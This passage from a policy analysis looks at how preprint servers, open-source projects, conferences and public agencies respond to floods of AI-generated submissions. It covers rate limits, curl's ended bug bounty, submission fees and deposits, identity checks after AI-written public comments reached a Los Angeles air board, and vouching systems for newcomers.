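Dietterich defends the cap as fair to other authors. Good papers can wait days or weeks while moderators deal with poor ones from a few people. In the invented example above, suppose moderators can handle 1,100 papers a month. Without a cap, the backlog grows by 440 a month, and the 900 people who sent one paper wait longer because 20 others sent 400 in total. Moderators volunteer their time for the whole community, and a cap stops a few people from using up so much of it.

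Avasthi uses the same statement to criticize arXiv. If a few authors cause the strain, the remedy should apply to them, not to a laboratory with three papers after two years of work or a student posting thesis chapters. Even a short delay can matter. If a rival group posts the same result on 20 October while the lab waits for 1 November, the rival will appear to have found it first.

arXiv does have remedies aimed at individuals. It can ask an author to submit less than the general limit allows, and in May it said it would ban people who submit AI slop for a year. But moderators have to read enough of someone's work to justify such a decision, and then perhaps defend it. They can apply the cap without accusing anyone. A yearly waiver like the political science journal's would help the lab without reopening the door to someone who sends 20 papers a month, though staff would have to handle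 the requests.

Counting rejected papers toward the cap is harder on authors with unusual work. Avasthi points out that one volunteer's judgement call can use up half of an author's monthly allowance, which encourages people to censor themselves. An author choosing between a safe paper and a strange one may send the safe one. But if arXiv did not count rejections, the cap would barely restrict the people with the most rejected papers. arXiv could return the slot when an author wins an appeal, which would at least correct the clear mistakes.

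Avasthi would rather use machines to handle the volume. Real research produces data, code and lab records, so authors could attach these and software could check whether the statistics and figures follow from them. Papers with good records would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. This should work better than machine referees given only the text, like those in Bichler and Gopal's example. It suits experiments and data analysis more than pure theory, which may have no data to attach.

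Cutts, a science journalist, doubts that a slower pace would be a loss, because publishing more papers is not the same as making more progress. Cutts compares the cap to Slowly, a pen-pal app that delays each message according to distance, and remembers writing more thoughtful letters there because there was no quick way to follow up. A cap may make papers more thoughtful too, but authors could also pack two studies into one long manuscript, which would take moderators longer to assess. Cutts also mentions that OSF Preprints, another server, responded to the flood more harshly by pausing submissions indefinitely in August 2025.

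The dispute is partly about what preprints are for. arXiv asks for complete and polished work, and hopes that authors limited to two papers a month will choose their strongest. Avasthi wants scientists to share a single figure, a failed experiment or a small change to a method while the work is still going on, so that other labs can use it. Under arXiv's limit, a researcher who wanted to post those three items separately would have to hold one back or combine them into a paper.

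## Rewards, fees and deposits

A rate limit caps how much people can send but doesn't change their motives for sending it. Forums can also try to change those motives by removing a reward that attracts bad contributions or by charging contributors. In 2026 the curl project stopped paying for reports of security flaws, and a large AI conference began charging many authors $100 a paper.

### When a report is worth sending

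A bug bounty is a reward for finding security flaws. Someone who cares only about the money will send a report when:

p × R > c

Here p is the chance that the project accepts the report, R is the reward, and c is what the report costs the sender, including time. According to Brockmeier, curl paid from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. The table shows the chance of acceptance a sender would need. It uses invented working times and values an hour at $30.

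| Work behind the report | Cost to sender | Chance needed for $500 | Chance needed for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | $600 | Never worthwhile | 6% |
| 2 hours | $60 | 12% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes with AI | $5 | 1% | 0.05% |

When AI writes the report, a one-in-2,000 chance of the top reward is enough to make it worth sending. Daniel Stenberg of curl thought this was why senders labelled every report critical. Repeated failure does not deter them either. If one report in 25 earns $500, the average report brings in $20, four times the $5 it cost to produce.

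The condition omits the maintainers' time, which is by far the larger cost. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides for a talk, quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time, or $36 per finding.

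People also report flaws for credit, practice or a line on a CV. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested that a student who wants a programming job could gain far more from AI-assisted contributions than the AI costs. If these benefits are worth V to the sender, the condition becomes p × (R + V) > c. Ending a bounty removes R, but when c is a few dollars, p × V may still exceed it.

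### The end of curl's bounty

The curl project started its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a website where researchers report flaws to companies and software projects. Stenberg told The Stack that it had led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, although curl's HackerOne page listed only $16,300. By his figures, the average reward was about $1,150, much nearer the bottom of the range than the top.

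Before AI, Stenberg estimated, about one in six reports to the curl project described a real vulnerability. In September 2025, when three or four reports were arriving each week, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing one could take from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members. By early 2026 only one report in 20 or 30 was valid. Asking senders to declare their use of AI had not helped, so the project ended its bug bounty on 31 January. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that rewards gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

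The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, then moved them back a month later.

| Date in 2026 | Where reports went | Reward | What Stenberg observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | HackerOne | $500 to $10,000 | One report in 20 to 30 valid |
| 4 February | GitHub | None | Little sign of a difference |
| 25 February | GitHub | None | Far fewer reports |
| April | HackerOne | None | 15–16% confirmed, about double the 2025 volume |
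| Late May | HackerOne | None | More than one report a day |

The April figures come from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), which adds that many more of the unconfirmed reports now described real bugs that were not security flaws. In one typical week that month, the team received seven reports and confirmed one. On a public holiday in May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours. In *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) noted that two years earlier, that many would have taken two months to arrive.

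### Separating the causes

The remark of 4 February came only four days after the bounty ended, too soon to show much. The incentive condition predicts the drop later that month, but Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) raises the possibility that people hadn't found the new place to send reports.

The return to HackerOne on 1 March helps to separate these explanations because it restored the old platform without the reward. If the move to GitHub alone had kept bad reports away, they should have come back in March. Reports did come back, but most were good. The change of platform can therefore explain why few reports arrived in February, but probably not the lasting change in quality.

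Better AI can explain much more of the change than the end of the bounty can. At the old rate of one valid report in 25, 100 reports would have included four valid ones. If ending the bounty had only driven away bad reports until 15.5 percent of the rest were valid, about 26 reports would have remained. Instead the volume doubled, and 15.5 percent of 200 reports is 31, nearly eight times as many real vulnerabilities as before. This comparison is rough, because the low rate comes from early 2026 and the volume from the whole of 2025. But withdrawing a payment can hardly have led people to find that many more flaws, whereas better tools could.

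When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend. The poll was informal, but it is unlikely that all of those projects had stopped paying rewards that winter. Projects can also receive bad reports without offering a bounty. At Stenberg's talk in early February, someone from a project that had never offered one said its AI-written security reports had risen by 600 percent.

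It is harder to say why the worthless reports disappeared. People who only wanted money may have left, or the same people may now have tools that test a flaw before reporting it, or both. Comparing curl with similar projects that kept their bounties would help, if those projects published how many of their reports were worthless.

Whatever the cause, curl kept receiving good reports without paying for them. This also follows from the incentive condition, because a fall in c reduces the reward that honest researchers need. Someone who wouldn't work unpaid for two weeks to find a real flaw may do it for credit if it takes only an evening.

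The maintainers were no better off. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) describes him spending almost all his days on security reports, on top of a working week that was already 50 hours or more. The reports were longer and more often right, so he could dismiss fewer of them quickly. In *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), he complained that very few reporters helped to fix what they had found. By October, when about ten reports a day were arriving, the project decided to handle minor flaws in public (covered in a later section). That month, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that the worthless reports had practically gone, and that a high volume of high-quality reports was a much harder problem.

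### A fee for each paper

IJCAI, one of the oldest AI conferences, charged $100 for each paper submitted to its 2026 meeting. Under IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), a paper was exempt if none of its authors appeared on any other submission. A researcher with one paper paid nothing. Submitting a second brought the total to $200, because the first lost its exemption too, and twenty papers cost $2,000.

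The conference spends the money on its reviewers. Under IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits*, those who took on extra papers get free registration, and others who delivered their reviews on time get discounts of 50 or 25 percent. The fee is too small to pay for the reviewing itself, and it works mainly by discouraging authors from submitting weak papers. NeurIPS, a larger conference, needed about 184,000 expert hours to review 30,709 submissions in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*. That is about six hours a paper, so $100 would pay reviewers less than $17 an hour.

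It is unclear how many did. The German Informatics Society's live report, *IJCAI 2026* (2026), gives 6,342 submissions and 858 acceptances. The programme chair, Diego Calvanese, partly credited the fee with limiting submissions. The listing site *Conference Information* shows 5,404 submissions for 2025, so the total seems to have risen by 17 percent, although the two counts may not cover the same tracks. NeurIPS submissions grew by about 42 percent over the same year. The fee may have slowed IJCAI's growth, but NeurIPS authors also had several more months to use improving AI tools.

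In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a message to a mailing list for programming-language researchers, Tiwari (2026) expected the fee to keep out papers written entirely by AI. But the exemption lets people avoid the fee by inventing authors. Someone who submits 50 machine-written papers under one name owes $5,000, but would owe nothing if each paper had a different invented name. The fee's effect therefore depends on whether the conference can recognise false identities.

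### Deposits

A fee charges good and bad contributions alike. With a deposit, people get their money back if the contribution turns out to be sound. If D is the deposit, sending a report is worthwhile when:

p × R − (1 − p) × D > c

If an AI-written report costs $5 and the reward is $500, the sender needs a 1 percent chance of success to break even. A $50 deposit, which the sender loses if the report fails, raises that to 10 percent. A careful researcher with a 50 percent chance of success can still expect to gain $220.

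Another reader of Brockmeier's article proposed a version for bug reports, in which senders would pay $10 and receive $20 if the bug was real. Senders would need to be right more than half the time to make money. At curl's confirmed rate in spring 2026, they would have lost an average of about $7 per report, even though the maintainers mostly considered these reports good.

The effect of a refundable deposit depends on which reports count as sound. In November 2026, an AI scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl, which had signed up for the scans. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed only five as vulnerabilities but classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. If curl had charged a deposit and refunded it only for vulnerabilities, it would have kept the money for 36 useful reports. It would also have had a financial reason to reject borderline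 reports, and senders would have had a reason to dispute every decision.

Economists have discussed similar schemes for journals. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) lists proposals to refund the submission fee when a journal accepts the paper, and to forbid universities from paying the fee for their staff. The ban would stop researchers from passing the fee on to their university. The refund would depend partly on luck, at least at a conference. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the second rejected half of those the first had accepted. Many researchers with good papers would therefore lose their money because of which committee reviewed them.

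### Computational postage

Forums could also require computing time for each post. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that an email sender's computer should have to solve a small puzzle for each message, with a solution the recipient can check almost instantly. If each puzzle took a minute, a person writing to a colleague would hardly notice, but one computer would need almost two years to send a million advertisements.

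The puzzle works better against millions of messages than against a flood of long reports. Ten security reports would need only ten minutes of computing but could still take the maintainers a week to assess. If an hour of computing costs 5 cents, the puzzle would have to run for 720 hours to cost as much as the $36 of checking in Contrast Security's example. A volunteer with an old laptop would then wait a month or more to report a bug, while a company with a data centre could send its report the same day.

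### Reviewing in exchange for submitting

Conferences more often ask authors to review papers than to pay money. ACL Rolling Review's *Incentives 2026* (2025) required every author of a paper to register as a reviewer, or the organisers would reject it unread. Reviewers who missed their deadlines could not see the reviews of their own papers until they had finished the overdue work. Reviewers are in short supply, and this requirement brings in more of them as submissions increase.

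Some authors cannot review papers. ICLR's organisers found that about 20 percent of submissions to the 2026 conference had no author on its reviewing committee. If every paper needs three reviews, the teams behind the other 80 percent have to provide an average of 3.75 reviews for each paper they submit. The organisers rejected a quarter of the papers with no author on the committee before full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. Some were excellent, so refusing them all would have been a loss. A rule that favours papers with a qualified reviewer also gives inexperienced authors a reason to list a co-author who can review but contributed nothing, and ICLR says it is watching for such "gift authorships".

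Other authors can review but do it badly. Shaochen Zhong (2026), in *Position*, calls compulsory reviewing a "slow-acting poison", because people who cannot decline will do just enough to protect their own papers. Some authors contributed only one specialised part of a paper and know little about the rest of the field. In 2025, CVPR rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors had abandoned their reviews or sent extremely poor ones. Zhong argues that such a harsh penalty can be used only in the worst cases, and that most bad reviews are merely thoughtless.

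Zhong would instead pay reviewers in points that several conferences accept. A review might earn one point and an emergency review two. Reviewers could spend five points to decline an assignment, or 100 to attend a conference free. *ReviewCoin* (2025) proposes that authors pay for their reviews in a digital currency run by the conferences. Both schemes would reward people who review well and often, but newcomers would start with nothing to spend. They would also face a version of curl's problem. If a chatbot can write a passable review in a minute, even one point may be worth collecting, so organisers would have to check the reviews' quality before paying for them.

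### People who cannot pay

A flat fee burdens some people much more than others. *The Price of Peer Review?* (2025), a researcher's blog post about the IJCAI fee, notes that $100 can be a minor item in an American laboratory's large grant but is a significant sum for laboratories in India and poorer countries. The exemption protects a student working alone but not one whose supervisor has another paper at the conference. The post adds that students learn from reviews even when their papers are rejected, so charging for submissions takes away some of their training. A lower fee for poorer countries would help, although someone submitting in bulk could then look for a co-author in one of them.

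Making authors wait instead of pay shifts the burden to different authors. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* cites work on balancing fees against slow decisions, because a high fee favours wealthy authors and a long wait favours those who already have permanent jobs.

Ending a bounty takes income from independent researchers, some of whom have no employer paying for their work. One payment of $1,150 can matter a great deal to someone in a country with low wages. Researchers who lost curl's bounty could not always count on another, since the Internet Bug Bounty, a separate programme, also paused its payouts in spring 2026. Some bug hunters still supported curl's decision. Joshua Rogers, known for finding flaws with AI, thought it was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. A project without rewards also has less to offer someone who could sell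 a serious flaw to criminals. Curl has had few such flaws, and as of May 2026 it had not published a high-severity one since October 2023.

Charging for contributions is least acceptable where people have a right to be heard. If a US agency charged even $10 for a comment on a proposed rule, only people willing to pay would be heard. A plant operator who knows that a flow meter freezes in winter might not pay to tell the agency, because he gains little personally from doing so. An industry group with millions at stake would pay for every comment it wanted to send. A deposit would be worse in one respect, because the agency would decide whether its own critics deserved their money back.

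## Identity checks, vouching and closed doors

An agency that cannot charge people for commenting can still ask them for proof of identity. Software projects have more freedom, and some now accept code only from people a maintainer has approved, or only from their own team. These defences all rely on information about the sender, obtained before anyone reads the contribution.

### 20,000 emails to an air-quality board

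The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district had estimated that the cleaner air would save about 2,500 lives. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

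The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

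Some of the emails looked odd. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted. Several messages that seemed to come from different people had the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the people whose names were on the emails and got five replies. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about the one sent in their name.

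Those three denials are good evidence that the campaign used some names without permission, although a person might forget having ticked a box on a campaign website. They show almost nothing about how often this happened. The share of false emails among those staff checked could be anywhere from under 2 percent, if all 167 people who didn't reply had really written, to 99 percent, if none of them had. Even if the five who replied were a random sample, three denials out of five would fit a true share anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably weren't, because someone who learns of a strange letter in their name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending it. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

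The district would have learned more from a smaller but more persistent check. Suppose staff had picked 100 names at random and kept telephoning until 80 people answered, and 40 of those denied writing the emails attributed to them. Between 40 and 60 of the 100 emails would then be false, depending on the 20 people not reached. Some sampling error would remain, but the district would know that false attribution was common.

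CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. He had earlier told a trade magazine that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, only one person in 25 had to agree for the campaign to produce 20,000 emails. Many of the senders could therefore be genuine, but three people denied writing the emails sent in their names. Whether the senders agreed to the emails is also a separate question from whether AI wrote them. A resident who approves a chatbot's letter has still taken part in the process, and people can forge letters without AI.

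Nobody can say for certain that the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. A writer for the law blog Legal Planet watched many board members cite concerned citizens when they explained their votes (*A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments*, 2026). But the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court, and Klink says almost 40 local governments opposed them. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, some worried about the cost of new appliances.

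### Other campaigns and new laws

Supporters of the rules asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes a similar request from lawmakers. When Takemura reported on the case in March 2026, no formal investigation had begun.

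Groups that had backed the rules built a website, Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, where residents can search the comments for their own names and discover a forgery without waiting for an agency to contact them. The site also makes it easier for anyone to look up which of their neighbours are listed as opposing the rules, including those who really did oppose them.

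A similar dispute arose in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business group, the Bay Area Council, used a platform called Speak4 to campaign against a rule on gas water heaters. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten emails that the named senders had not authorised. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company paid by the Council had sent at least 85 of the letters, and that the oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the quarter of the campaign. The Council did not say what the money was for. Officials in North Carolina have replied to constituents who had never written to them, and SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) mentions seemingly fake comments there.

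People were submitting comments under false names on a large scale before chatbots. In 2017 the FCC received a record 22 million comments on its proposed net neutrality rule. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1736*, an analysis of a lobbying bill. Contractors working for the broadband industry had sent more than 8.5 million comments. AI makes such a campaign harder to spot because it can word every forged letter differently, which defeats software that groups near-copies.

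California passed two laws on the subject in 2026. One forbids companies that employ lobbyists to contact state officials under a fake identity or in someone's name without permission (California State Assembly, 2026). The ban already applied to lobbyists themselves, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026). Since the air district is a regional body, the law may not cover emails to its board.

The governor signed the other law on 30 September. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids knowingly using AI "to falsely represent that a natural person" contacted a government agency. The ban applies only when AI is used, so if CiviClick's denial is true, a campaign like this one would fall outside it even if every name were false. The law also states that AI systems are not members of the public under the state's rules on meetings, records and regulation. People may still use AI for their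 own comments if they send about as many as an ordinary person would.

### What each check proves

Laws can punish a forger afterwards, but an agency may want to know who is writing before it posts or counts a comment. The checks range from asking the commenter to click a link to requiring a government-issued document.

| Check | What it stops | What still gets through | What the sender reveals |
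|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed email | Using an address without access to its mailbox | One person with many addresses, under any names | A working email address |
| Test for being human | Simple automated senders | Paid helpers and capable AI agents | Very little |
| Verified name | Most forgeries and duplicate accounts | Real people who send what a campaign gives them | Legal identity, at least to the checker |
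| Proof of personhood | Several accounts for one person | People who lend or sell their credential | That a real person has not commented before |

To confirm an email address, the forum sends it a link and accepts the comment only after someone clicks it. If a campaign enters a resident's real address, the resident gets the link and learns about the comment. But a campaign can create its own address for each resident and click every link itself. Clicking a link shows only that someone controls the mailbox, so the forum still can't tell whether that person is the resident named on the comment.

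Real supporters may also fail to click a confirmation link. In the air district's check, only 2 of 172 people confirmed their emails. At that rate, discarding every unconfirmed comment would have reduced 20,000 emails to about 230. More people would probably click a link that arrived seconds after they commented, when they were expecting it, but agencies should test this before discarding any comments.

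A human verification test asks the sender to solve a small puzzle or uses software to judge whether they use the page as a person would. It can keep out a simple program that submits the same form thousands of times. Current AI agents can pass many of these tests, and a campaign can pay people to pass the rest. Puzzles based on pictures or sounds can also keep out people with disabilities. Planning Magazine reports that the South Coast district is considering human verification for every comment. Such a check would not by itself have exposed a person who typed in someone else's name.

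Senders might verify their names by uploading an identity document or logging in through a bank. This is the most direct defence against forgery, but it excludes people without the right documents and creates a store of personal data that someone could steal. Asking for a postcode is much less intrusive but also much weaker, because a campaign that works from a database of residents probably has their postcodes already.

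Many public bodies publish more about commenters than people expect. South Coast AQMD (2026) warned people commenting on a rule that June that their addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses could be released as public records. The district still accepted comments by ordinary email at the time. If it asks for more proof of identity, it will have to decide which details to keep and who may see them.

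Proof of personhood is meant to prevent duplicate accounts without revealing names. Suppose a post office checks Maria's passport and gives her one digital credential. The credential depends on a secret number that stays on her phone and that the post office approves without seeing. When Maria comments on an air-quality rule, her phone combines the secret number with the docket's name to produce a code. The phone then sends the agency the code and a mathematical proof that the code came from an approved secret number.

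The agency can check the proof but cannot work out Maria's secret or her name. If she comments on the same docket again, her phone produces the same code, so the agency knows that one person has written twice. On a different docket she gets a different code, and the two agencies cannot tell from the codes that she wrote to both. An agency could therefore count people without collecting their names. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and community feedback at Berkeley, has suggested granting people anonymity after validating them, and this is one way to do it.

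The system depends on the post office to give each person only one credential. If three organisations each issue one and the agency accepts them all, Maria can comment three times. She could also sell access to her credential. At $5 each, a campaign could buy access to 20,000 credentials for $100,000, which would stop a prankster but perhaps not an industry with millions at stake. The credential does not contain Maria's name, so she could still sign a comment as her neighbour. The agency would have to leave names off or mark them as unverified.

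Such credentials would also make rate limits harder to evade. Someone limited to two papers a month could no longer submit twenty more by inventing ten people, but could still ask ten real colleagues to submit for them.

None of these checks stops a real person from sending machine-written text. Maria could even let an AI agent use her credential unsupervised.

### Comments without a name

People sometimes have good reasons to hide their names. A worker who knows that a factory switches off its filters at night might fear losing their job if a manager sees their comment about it. One of California's open-meeting laws allows people to comment under an alias or without giving their name or address.

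Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, objected to the second California bill, arguing that officials could not reliably tell human comments from machine ones without invading commenters' privacy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could simply declare someone to be an AI and leave their comment out of the record. Legislators responded by adding the protection for people who use AI to take part themselves, but the signed text still gives agencies no procedure for deciding doubtful cases.

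The law lets agencies use the tools that AI companies must provide for detecting their own systems' output. According to the committee, these tools cover images, audio and video, so they might expose a computer-generated speaker at an online meeting but would not show whether AI had written a comment.

An agency can reduce the pressure to identify people by handling the evidence in comments separately from the count of people who support or oppose a rule. It can send an inspector to a factory at night without knowing the name of the worker who reported a problem, but it needs some assurance of who is writing if it wants to tell its board that 20,000 residents oppose a rule. The agency could send anonymous comments to the staff who examine arguments and leave them out of any total it presents as a number of people. This would not help with personal stories that nobody can check, and anonymity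 may matter most to the people who send those.

### Endorsement and vouching

Research servers and software projects often rely less on a contributor's legal name than on whether a trusted person will vouch for the contributor. arXiv has used endorsement for more than twenty years. An established author in a field can endorse a newcomer, who may then submit papers in that field. The endorser should know the newcomer or look at the paper, but does not have to check that the results are correct.

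arXiv used to exempt many people with a university or laboratory email address. Since early 2026, such an address has no longer been enough on its own, and newcomers also need an earlier arXiv paper in the field or a personal endorsement. An email address shows only where someone works or studies, and a student with one can generate a paper as easily as anyone else.

Endorsement makes it harder to create many accounts, because each needs an expert willing to vouch for it. It doesn't stop an established author from starting to send machine-written papers. Getting endorsed is also much easier for a doctoral student who can ask a supervisor than for a retired engineer who has never met an academic in the field. The engineer has to write to strangers, who must then decide whether to read an unsolicited manuscript, so some of the moderators' work moves to endorsers.

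Ghostty, the terminal program whose disclosure rules came up earlier, adopted a vouching system in February 2026. Its founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, uses AI heavily himself. RedMonk, a firm of software analysts, quotes him describing the project's AI policy as "an anti-idiot stance" and not an anti-AI one. The previous month the project had said that bad pull requests were up roughly tenfold, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. Under the new system, a newcomer went through these steps:

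1. The newcomer opened a public discussion called a Vouch Request, written in their own words and without AI.
2. A maintainer decided whether to vouch for them.
3. If the maintainer agreed, the newcomer could send a pull request. Work made with AI also had to address an issue that the maintainers had already accepted.
4. If someone sent a pull request without being vouched for, software closed it automatically.
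5. Maintainers could put repeat offenders on a public denouncement list, and a bot would then close anything else they sent.

The maintainers save time because a short request is quicker to read than a patch. Suppose 100 newcomers each send a patch in a month, and each patch takes half an hour to review. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours. If the maintainers instead spend two minutes on a request from each newcomer and admit 30 of them, they spend a little over three hours on requests and 15 on patches. A chatbot could write the request too, but approval would only give the sender the right to submit a first patch, and a maintainer could withdraw that right.

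When Stenberg tried bans at curl, people could evade them by opening new accounts. Vouching also addresses this weakness, because under Ghostty's system a new account has no access until a maintainer grants it.

The denouncement list is riskier. Other projects can consult it, so they don't each have to discover the same offender. But if Ghostty's maintainers listed someone unfairly, every project that copied the list would repeat the mistake without looking at that person's work. A beginner who sent two careless patches at sixteen could still be barred from projects at twenty. An expiry date, a way to appeal and a record of what the person did would reduce this harm.

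Vouching can spread in the same way, if one project accepts people whom another has approved. This would spare experienced programmers from starting again at every project, but it would also help people who already have connections. GitHub mentions predecessors such as Advogato, an early site where programmers certified one another, and the chain of sign-offs on Linux patches.

### Earning trust through small fixes

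The maintainers of the game engine Godot use a contributor's record in place of a personal recommendation. Under the policy Godot announced in 2026, anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests counts as new. New contributors need explicit permission from maintainers before they propose a feature or a significant reorganisation of the code, but they can fix bugs and improve the documentation without it.

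If a newcomer sends one fix at a time and each takes three weeks to review, they will need twelve weeks to reach four merged fixes and lift the restriction. Meanwhile, they learn how the program fits together, and maintainers learn how the newcomer responds to criticism. A patch that reorganises half the engine would take far longer to review, and both sides would learn less from it if it failed.

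Godot's planned rules also forbid autonomous agents and any substantial use of AI to write code. Contributors may not use AI to write to maintainers either, although they may use machine translation if a person wrote the original. Without these restrictions, a contributor could meet the requirement for merged patches by sending four correct bug fixes that an AI tool produced in an afternoon, without having learned anything. As with other bans, Godot's maintainers will often have to rely on contributors' honesty about using AI.

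A milder approach lets newcomers send anything, but only one piece at a time. The maintainers of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, adopted that limit in March 2026. According to codenote, it was one of six changes they made to their AI rules in about four months, as people found ways around each earlier version.

### Closing to outsiders

Some maintainers have decided that even sorting newcomers takes too long. GitHub now lets project owners restrict pull requests to collaborators (people they have given access) or turn pull requests off. Owners can also temporarily limit what certain users can do when a project comes under sudden pressure. GitHub has considered a less drastic control, requiring every pull request to refer to an existing issue.

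tldraw, a toolkit for building online whiteboards, closed its doors shortly before GitHub announced these controls. In January 2026 its founder, Steve Ruiz, said the project would automatically close all pull requests from outsiders. People could still report bugs and join discussions. Ruiz called the policy temporary, until GitHub provided better tools for managing contributions.

Ruiz's own use of AI had caused part of the problem. He had a command that turned his hasty notes into full issues on the project's public tracker, and some of those issues were wrong. Outsiders gave those to their own AI tools and sent back patches for problems that did not exist. In RedMonk's account, he concluded that it was easier to generate a fix himself than to clean up someone else's generated patch. He also asked why he would want outside code at all if writing it had become the easy part.

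That argument is strongest for routine code that a maintainer could have asked a model to write. It is weaker when an outsider knows something the maintainer doesn't, such as how the program fails on an unusual device. tldraw can still receive that knowledge through a bug report, but it loses the people who would have tested a fix on the device and maintained it.

Jazzband, a collective that maintained 84 Python projects, had a more serious problem because its members could all change code directly. This was manageable when the worst likely accident was someone accepting the wrong patch, but it became too dangerous once automated spam was arriving and the collective had to trust more than 3,000 members. In March its founder, Jannis Leidel, stopped admitting members and announced that the organisation would shut down by the end of 2026.

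Public bodies can close one submission channel and keep others open. In April 2026, Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who handles appeals over requests for environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email and now takes them only by web form or post. Officials hoped the form's word limit would discourage long AI-generated appeals, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). One official pointed out that people could paste AI text into the form. A colleague replied that the form would at least make the complaint easier to find, since staff risked missing or misreading a point in the longest emails.

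Other staff worried about people who were not comfortable with technology and about the office's duties under equality law. Keeping the postal route helps, but letters are slower, and some disabled people may be unable to write one without help. The office told TheStory.ie that it had no evidence of automated appeals, only of many more people using AI to write their own. A word limit would address that problem more directly than any identity check.

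### The effect on newcomers

Maintainers have explained why they introduced these restrictions, but there is very little evidence of what happened to newcomers afterwards. GitHub concedes that its controls can hurt newcomers but gives no figures. codenote's catalogue covers the rules of more than a dozen projects but doesn't count newcomers before and after the rules took effect. The effect on anonymous commenters is just as uncertain, because an agency cannot easily count the people who closed the page when asked for identification.

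A fall in newcomers' pull requests would not by itself show whether vouching had helped a project. A project might receive 1,000 of them a year, of which 50 are good, and after introducing vouching receive 100, of which 40 are good. The total would fall by 90 percent but the number of good ones by only 20 percent, and maintainers would have 900 fewer to read. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the ten good contributors who gave up. The project has lost little if each would have sent one pull request and left, but it may have lost more than it saved if two of them would have become maintainers.

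Projects could measure this by counting how many people have a first patch accepted each month and how many are still contributing a year later. They would need to compare themselves with similar projects that stayed open, because AI is changing the number of newcomers everywhere. The curl project, for example, still takes pull requests from strangers and has recently had a record number of newcomers (see the next section). It would be hard to tell from Ghostty's figures alone whether vouching had discouraged people or only slowed an increase.

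People outside established networks are probably the most likely to give up. A programmer at a large company can ask a colleague to introduce them to a maintainer. Someone who taught themselves to program in a small town and writes hesitant English has to make a good impression in a short public request. Ghostty's rule against AI-written requests makes this harder. Godot is easier on such people because it asks newcomers for a few useful fixes rather than connections, and it allows machine translation.

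Maintainers reply that an exhausted team serves newcomers badly too. Reviewing a beginner's patch often takes longer than writing the fix oneself. Godot's maintainers say they found it rewarding because their feedback helped teach someone who might later become a reviewer. When a contributor only passes the comments to a chatbot, nobody learns anything, and the time spent reviewing is harder to justify. If reviewers then leave, the next sincere beginner will wait months for an answer, even though the project is officially open to everyone.

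Craig McLuckie, who runs the software company Stacklok, told RedMonk that ambitious young engineers used to take on the easy tasks that projects set aside for beginners, and gradually became part of the community. He said such a task now attracts many poor AI-generated patches in less than 24 hours. A beginner who spends a weekend on it will find a long queue ahead of them and a maintainer who no longer expects good work. That beginner may be better off if the project asks contributors for a few sentences about who they are.

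This defence is more convincing for a volunteer project than for a public authority. A programmer whom Ghostty turns away can copy the code and change their own version, but Los Angeles residents who lack the right documents cannot set up another air-quality board. The district would therefore need to offer them another way to be heard before requiring everyone to prove their identity.

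## Separate channels for different kinds of contribution

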